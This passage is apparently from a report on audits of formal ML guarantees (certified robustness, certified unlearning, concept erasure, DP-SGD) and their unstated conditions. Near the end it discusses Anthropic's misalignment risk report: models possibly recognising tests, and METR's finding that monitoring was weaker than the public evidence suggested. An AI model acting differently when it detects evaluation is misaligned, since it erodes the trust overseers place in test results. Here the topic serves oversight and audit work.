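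The document's examples of real attacks show how little an L2 certificate might help. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several US states were using. People wore masks, showed deepfakes or used pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

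In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing website detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating the smallest change that would fool the detector. These 100 examples probably understate the problem, because a web page that fooled the detector completely wouldn't have been marked as uncertain.

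A mask, a wig or a cropped image usually changes far more pixel values than a certified radius allows. The attacks show that real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. They aren't evidence that certification failed, because NIST doesn't report that any of these systems had a robustness certificate.

### Does certified unlearning satisfy a duty to delete?

Papers on unlearning often cite Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The right applies on six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and has five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe privacy laws much more broadly, as requiring that "knowledge associated with training data" can be deleted. A model may have learned that knowledge from many sources,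 and much of it may not be personal data.

How Article 17 applies to trained models is unsettled. In Shrishak's view, a company must delete both the personal data and its influence on the model. Bogen and colleagues report that machine learning researchers commonly read the law this way, but that the question is still debated. Someone who claims that a certificate satisfies Article 17 is therefore comparing a precise theorem with a duty of uncertain scope.

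The EDPB has set out a more definite test for a related question, which is whether a model trained on personal data can be considered anonymous and therefore outside data protection law. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) advises regulators to accept this claim only if there is an insignificant likelihood of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or through the model's answers to queries. Regulators should consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

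An unlearning certificate doesn't establish anonymity in this sense:

- It covers the people in the forget set, while the EDPB's test covers everyone whose data the company used for training. A company could perfectly unlearn one person's record while its model still repeats a million other people's addresses.
- It compares the model with one trained on the remaining data. The EDPB's test has no such baseline, so a company can't excuse a leak by showing that a retrained model would leak too.

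The certificate is stricter in another respect, because it covers observers with unlimited time and computing power, whereas the EDPB considers only means reasonably likely to be used. A company could therefore meet either standard without meeting the other.

The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should look for, but adds that neither the presence nor the absence of any listed measure is conclusive. Successful tests against known attacks are evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

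If a company trained its model on data it had no right to use, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase some or all of the dataset or retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary. Velli (2024) notes that the opinion also restates people's right to request erasure in such cases. A company that offered certified unlearning instead of retraining would have to persuade the regulator that the result is close enough to a retrained model. Shrishak calls retraining effective, but his report isn't the EDPB's official position.

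Even retraining a model without the disputed data may not prevent the outputs people object to. Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are often both called "unlearning": removing the influence of training data, and preventing certain outputs. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its dataset contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without the copyrighted images, so a certificate with ε = 0 would be correct, but Disney might still object.

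Users can also put removed information back by including it in a prompt. A model that never trained on a person's medical records might infer an illness from details the user supplies and patterns in other patients' data. An output filter might catch that answer, but it may need to store the information it is supposed to block.

The law sometimes requires a company to limit what people see without requiring it to delete the underlying data. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the results that people in the EU see when they search for someone's name, but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A company couldn't use an unlearning certificate to show that it had met such an order, or a filter to show that it had removed anyone's data from its model.

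*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) found similar problems in AI regulation more broadly. It examines several ways unlearning might help companies comply, and in many of them identifies critical gaps between what compliance would need and what current methods can do. Bogen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't present unlearning alone as a general solution for legal compliance. They suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, since perfect results are unlikely.

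### Does the word "guarantee" create false security?

Cullen and colleagues worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards, leaving themselves open to attacks the certificate doesn't cover. They compare this to differential privacy, where a company can advertise a technical guarantee without disclosing how much protection it provides.

This is also their reply to the view that any improvement helps. Suppose monitoring catches half of all attacks, whatever their size, and a certificate blocks the 30% of attacks that stay within its radius. A company that uses both stops 65%, because monitoring catches half of the remaining 70%. If the company drops monitoring because it thinks the model is already safe, it stops only 30%, less than the 50% it stopped before it had a certificate.

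They also consider the objection that certificates are still a research topic, and that specialists understand their limits. They respond that other people will eventually make decisions based on these certificates, and may not know that "robust" refers to one norm and one radius. Specialists also cause some of the confusion, because they often describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, even though the current label may already be wrong.

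This argument is a plausible prediction, but Cullen and colleagues don't present a study in which a certificate misled users or led a company to drop other safeguards. They cite research on how people's expectations of privacy shape their behaviour, and on how clear explanations of privacy technology can increase confidence in it. They recommend studying how the presentation of robustness certificates affects users' expectations. Until someone does this, nobody will know how often the 65% and 30% cases each occur.

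Readers may misunderstand a guarantee even when its norm and radius are stated. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little without context, since all the other examples in a dataset might lie within that distance, or none might.

### The dispute over proofs for whole AI systems

A similar argument concerns proposals to prove that entire AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses machines that make DNA to order. A verifier would have to prove, for each requested sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

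Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not to the world. To prove that a new virus is harmless, the verifier would need an accurate model of how it behaves in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell, which contained about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating one would also require detailed measurements of the body's starting state.

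The critics point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what formal verification can do. Engineers used it to check that the landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs in its own design, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

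Defenders reply that this objection applies to a stronger claim than they need. To show that a machine will refuse to make any sequence on a list of dangerous pathogens, its designers would have to prove only that its software compares each order with the list correctly and that nobody can bypass the check. They wouldn't need to simulate the human body.

Each side is right about a different specification. The narrow proof looks achievable, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The broad proof would cover one, but it depends on a biological model that would be very hard to build. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't overstate a theorem, since it states that its guarantees are relative to a world model, but people who read only the title could still expect more than the proposal offers.

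### How strong is the evidence of harm?

There is only weak evidence that overstated guarantees have caused harm in deployed AI systems. None of the cases above includes a documented injury, loss or security breach caused by someone reading a theorem too broadly. Research papers do overstate guarantees, but the known effects are mostly limited to other research.

One reason for the lack of reported harm may be that few companies rely on these proofs. In 2022, Jin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no certified defence in deployment. Three years later, Cullen and colleagues still described certification research as far from practical use. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that the guarantees are safe to rely on.

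The closest evidence from everyday practice concerns ordinary databases. In 2025, thirty-two privacy regulators examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations responded. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it. Some only replaced names with codes or masked part of a record, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some large organisations used weaker techniques than medium-sized ones. These organisations treated a weaker operation as removal, a mistake also seen in machine learning, although no theorem was involved here.

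Half of the regulators that responded also raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for erasing data from backups and waited for new backups to overwrite the old ones. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if they restore old data. Companies that store old versions of their models face the same problem. If a company unlearns a person's record and later restores a version from before the unlearning, for example after a cyberattack, the record's influence returns and the unlearning certificate doesn't apply to the restored model.

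## What would an audit of the conditions require?

A certificate can be valid on the day a company issues it and void a month later, for example after staff restore an old backup. An audit therefore needs a record that people keep up to date. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the object, the property, the adversary class and the numbers.
2. List the theorem's conditions, then add whatever else must be true for the running program to match the object in the theorem.
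3. Choose a check for each condition.
4. Set a pass mark before running the check, and name one person who can withdraw the claim if the condition fails.
5. Write down which changes void the condition, such as retraining, new hardware or a different mix of users, and repeat the check after each of them.

A proof can settle some conditions. For instance, a company that scales every input of a logistic regression to a length of 1 or less can prove a limit on how steep the loss is. Other conditions need a test on data, monitoring in use, or evidence about the process, such as a log of which program ran. Some can't be checked, and the company should mark them as unchecked.

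An auditor has to set the pass mark before seeing the score, because afterwards they can nearly always find a mark that the system passes. Before their main experiment on face photographs, He and colleagues fixed their criteria and kept the photographs of 80% of the people in the dataset sealed.

### Writing the conditions down

The developers of seL4 have published a list of this kind in *What the Proofs Assume*. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and it has a proof that its C code meets a formal specification. The list has seven assumptions, two of which concern code that the proof leaves out: about 340 lines of assembly language on ARM chips, and about 1,200 lines that run while the kernel starts. The developers argue that a complete list saves work because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many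 thousands of lines.

The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers write that they know this assumption is false, so the conclusion covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. They also ask readers to trust that they found all the necessary conditions for one part of memory management, because the proof checker can't confirm this.

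Another assumption is that no device other than the processor and its memory unit corrupts memory by writing to it directly. seL4 can't enforce this, so builders must validate it for their own systems, according to a reply on the seL4 mailing list. The person responsible for a condition may therefore work outside the organisation that wrote the proof. The seL4 project also keeps a list of verified configurations, since some properties hold only on certain chips and settings. A builder who changes either has to check which proofs still apply.

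The claim can be very narrow. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points and establish that the test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is narrower than a proof that the libraries are secure. The claim doesn't cover an app that uses one of the libraries on a phone with an ARM chip, and a function that returns a wrong answer without crashing may not violate it.

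According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs run to 180 million lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing specifications and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the narrow scope of the library proofs fits it.

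Safety engineers use a related document called an assurance case. It sets out a claim, the argument and evidence for it, and ideally the findings that would defeat it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's models, has a similar form. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims, then lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. The entry in an audit record on what voids each condition serves the same purpose as this list.

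### Where to look first

An auditor with little time should start where the proved part of a system meets the rest. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

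One server, for example, assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and it crashed when the network split a request. Two of the bugs in the tools could make a verifier accept incorrect programs.

These connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focuses on them and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but machine learning systems have similar connecting code, which scales pixels before they reach a classifier, draws training batches, or passes deletion requests to the training program.

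Differentially private training programs often don't sample data the way their privacy proof assumes. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence on an update and adds noise. Its usual proof assumes that every example enters every batch independently, with a fixed probability. An observer then can't tell which updates used a given example, and this uncertainty lowers ε. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and split it into batches of equal size, which is faster, but people commonly report the ε for independent sampling.

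*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares independent sampling with shuffling in an idealised version of training with 10,000 batches. With noise of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 for independent sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. Shuffling added almost no protection in this setting, since taking the examples in a fixed order gives an ε of about 11.00.

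An auditor could have found the mismatch by reading the code that loads the data. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD reports shuffling the data in practice and assuming independent sampling "for ease of analysis". TensorFlow Privacy, a library for this kind of training, includes a reminder of the assumption. The condition was written down, but nobody had to act when it failed. According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), nobody appeared to have used independent sampling for private training on massive datasets. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still described shuffling as the standard choice in practice.

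In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the leak in real training. For a small image network with a reported ε of 1.0 and batches of 100, they found an ε of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was 0.96, so an auditor who tested only that size would have found nothing wrong. They also found two careless variants of shuffling in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training. One of them raised a supposed ε of 0.1 to at least 1.0.

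Besides reminding people, software can block unreviewed components by default. OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, makes users switch on an option before they can run components whose proofs haven't completed its review.

### A record for an eraser

The three records below are for invented systems, and the pass marks are examples. A company would set its own based on the harm it wants to prevent.

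Suppose a company ranks job applicants with a linear classifier. A language model turns each CV into 768 numbers, and LEACE removes gender from those numbers after being fitted on 100,000 CVs, half of them from women. The claim is that, for CVs like these, no linear score computed from the edited numbers has a noticeably different average for women and men.

| Condition | Check | Pass mark | Person responsible | What voids it |
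|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit makes the averages equal on the fitting data | Recalculate both averages | No entry differs by more than a millionth of a standard deviation | Software engineer | A new language model or a new fit |
| The gender labels are correct | Recheck 500 labels by hand | At most 1 error | Data manager | A new source of labels |
| New CVs resemble the fitting data | Each month, train a logistic regression to guess gender from 10,000 new CVs, and test it on 10,000 others | AUROC below 0.55 | Data scientist | New countries, professions or CV formats |
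| Only the linear classifier receives the edited CVs | Inspect the code and the access lists | No other recipient | Product manager | A new ranking model, or sharing the data |
| Nonlinear and within-profession leaks are tolerable (the theorem doesn't cover them) | Attack with neural networks that know the profession | Set by the company; report the worst profession | Outside auditor | A better attack |

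One error in 500 labels means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. It doesn't show that the errors are random, so the data manager should also look at which labels were wrong.

The monthly test understates what a better attacker could do. A logistic regression trained on 10,000 CVs finds only part of any remaining signal. If both groups follow normal distributions, a score of 0.55 means an attacker with unlimited data could reach about 0.60. The company also needs to know the gender of new applicants to run the test. It can ask them, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

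Whether a claim about new people is realistic depends on the sample size. He and colleagues required at least 50 examples of every combination of task label and attribute before fitting an eraser. That minimum was enough for an experiment but doesn't guarantee protection. If people with the attribute are a small minority, limiting the best linear attack to an AUROC of 0.55 takes about 24,000 of them, by the earlier rough formula for sampling error. Dunedin Hospital had 170 X-rays with a chest tube and no pneumothorax. A hospital with so few would have to mark the condition as failed for new patients and fit the edit on each batch it releases.

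### A record for a smoothed classifier

A factory photographs metal parts with a camera in a locked cabinet, and a smoothed classifier labels each part sound or faulty. Each certificate uses 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph, with a noise level of 0.5. The claim is that perturbing the photograph by less than the certified radius, measured in L2 norm, doesn't change the label.

| Condition | Check | Pass mark | Person responsible | What voids it |
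|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory runs the certified program and weights | Compare digital fingerprints of the files at every start | Exact match | Production engineer | Retraining, or skipping the vote to save time |
| The base classifier gives the same answers as during certification | Replay 3,000 stored noisy pictures | No changed label | Software engineer | A new chip, number format or library |
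| The noise has the stated distribution | Review the code and the origin of the random number generator | Approved version only | Security engineer | Any update to either |
| Sampling errors are rare enough | Calculate from the number of certificates | At most a 5% chance of any false radius in a million certificates | Statistician | More certificates than planned |
| Disturbances stay below the radius | Photograph the same part twice, 1,000 times | Largest difference below the radius | Production engineer | A new camera, lamp or cable |
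| The labels are right | Experts inspect 1,000 certified parts a month | At most 12 errors | Quality manager | A new design of part |

The second row has to name the hardware and software exactly, since what Szász and colleagues call practical soundness depends on them.

Satisfying the fourth row reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 1.9 to 1.8. To limit the chance of even one false certificate among a million to 5%, the factory can divide 5% by a million and use an error probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per certificate instead of the usual 0.1%. The 5% limit holds even if the program reuses the same noise for every picture.

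The fifth row may fail with ordinary equipment. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, camera noise that changes each entry by one brightness level has an L2 norm of about 1.5, which is larger than many certified radii. A pass would not show that the condition holds when someone deliberately tampers with the cable.

Finding twelve errors in 1,000 inspected parts supports an error rate below 2%. The factory needs this check because a wrong label can still receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that users can currently rely only on the absence of a certificate. On that view, the factory should send every part without a certificate to a human inspector.

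### A record for an unlearning service

A company fits a logistic regression to 10,001 customers' records, using features from a network trained only on public data. It removes customers from the model using Guo and colleagues' method, with a penalty of λ = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The company claims that the result is within ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ of retraining, as long as deletion requests don't depend on the published model.

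| Condition | Check | Pass mark | Person responsible | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has a length of at most 1 | The program rejects longer inputs | No exceptions | Data engineer | A new feature network |
| Training reached the minimum | Measure the slope that remains | At most 0.001 | Machine learning engineer | Any retraining |
| The leftover slopes fit the allowance of 0.227 | Add 0.01 for each deletion to the slope left by training | At most 22 deletions | Privacy officer | The 23rd deletion |
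| Nobody outside knows the noise | Delete it after training and search logs and backups | No copy found | Security engineer | A leak |
| The deleted records influenced nothing else | Plant 100 invented customers, delete them, restore a backup and search for them | None found | Data manager | A new use of customer data |
| Requests don't depend on the published model | None | None | Privacy officer | Publishing the model puts it in doubt |

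Twenty-two deletions are few for a service with 10,001 customers. With the tighter limit that Guo and colleagues calculate from the data, the company can make many more, but it has to calculate and store a new figure after each one.

Nobody can check the last condition, because nobody can tell from a request why someone made it. The company has therefore included the condition in its claim. It could instead retrain with fresh noise for every request, but then it wouldn't need the unlearning method.

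An auditor can also attack the claimed ε directly. The July 2026 audit of unlearning methods assumed δ = 0, but Annamalai and colleagues use a formula that allows for δ:

ε ≥ ln( (1 − β − δ) / α )

Here α is an upper confidence limit on how often the attack wrongly answers "deleted", and β is the same limit on how often it misses a real deletion. This test was developed for private training, but the definition of unlearning has the same form. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a customer's record and deletes the record from each, then trains 1,000 models without it. The attack answers "deleted" for 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. At 95% confidence, α is 0.018 and β is 0.918, so ε is at least 1.5 and the company's claim is false.

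### Access, cost and independence

An auditor of concept erasure needs the code, the edited representations and the labels. For certified robustness, the auditor needs the running program. Certified unlearning requires the most, because the auditor has to rerun training or get evidence about the process.

The computing time varies just as much. Retraining a logistic regression on a million photographs took Guo and colleagues 124 seconds, so 2,000 runs would take about three days. For the small image network in the July 2026 audit, 2,000 cycles of training and unlearning would occupy one graphics card for two to three months. Certifying a million photographs at 53 seconds each would keep one machine busy for about 20 months, so the factory might certify only a sample.

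Many of the other checks in the three records need little computing, but they do need staff time and someone with the authority to stop a product. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the product's success. Independence also matters for tools, since two verifiers that share a library can produce the same error.

Restricted access can change what an auditor concludes. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked from the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review did not involve a theorem, but an auditor of a theorem's conditions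 would face the same problem.

They still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Someone who read only the public version might have attributed the low risk more to the monitoring, and so expected the risk to stay low with more capable models.

The reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access when it later assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The terms let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR also published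 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Any auditor who accepts redactions should ask for at least these rights, because otherwise readers can't tell how much of the argument is missing.

A precise pass mark also leaves less room for outside reviewers to disagree about whether a system has passed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

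Customers can't judge a guarantee without its conditions, and seL4's developers publish theirs. But publishing everything would help attackers, who could use a certified radius to skip changes that aren't worth trying. A sensible compromise is to publish the claim, the conditions, and the checks with their dates and results, and to give individual certificates, working attacks and personal data only to the auditor.

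### The limits of testing

Tests can refute a condition more easily than they can confirm it. One changed label among the factory's 3,000 replayed pictures would show that the classifier no longer behaves as it did during certification. If no label changes, the factory can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 pictures would get a different label. In general, if n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/n, so supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials. Even then, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that fail.

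Too little data can also hide a leak. When He and colleagues attacked chest X-ray representations from two of their image models, the data for choosing the best attack included only one to nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so they had to use a cruder score. That score sometimes ranked logistic regression above a neural network. The chosen attacks reached AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 within diagnoses, while the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

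No test can show that future attackers will stay inside the adversary class. An auditor can try every known attack and inspect the access controls, but the findings apply only at the time of the audit. The CV company's claim depends on keeping the edited representations away from nonlinear predictors. Its access list may be correct on the day of the audit, but an employee may send the representations to a supplier the following week.
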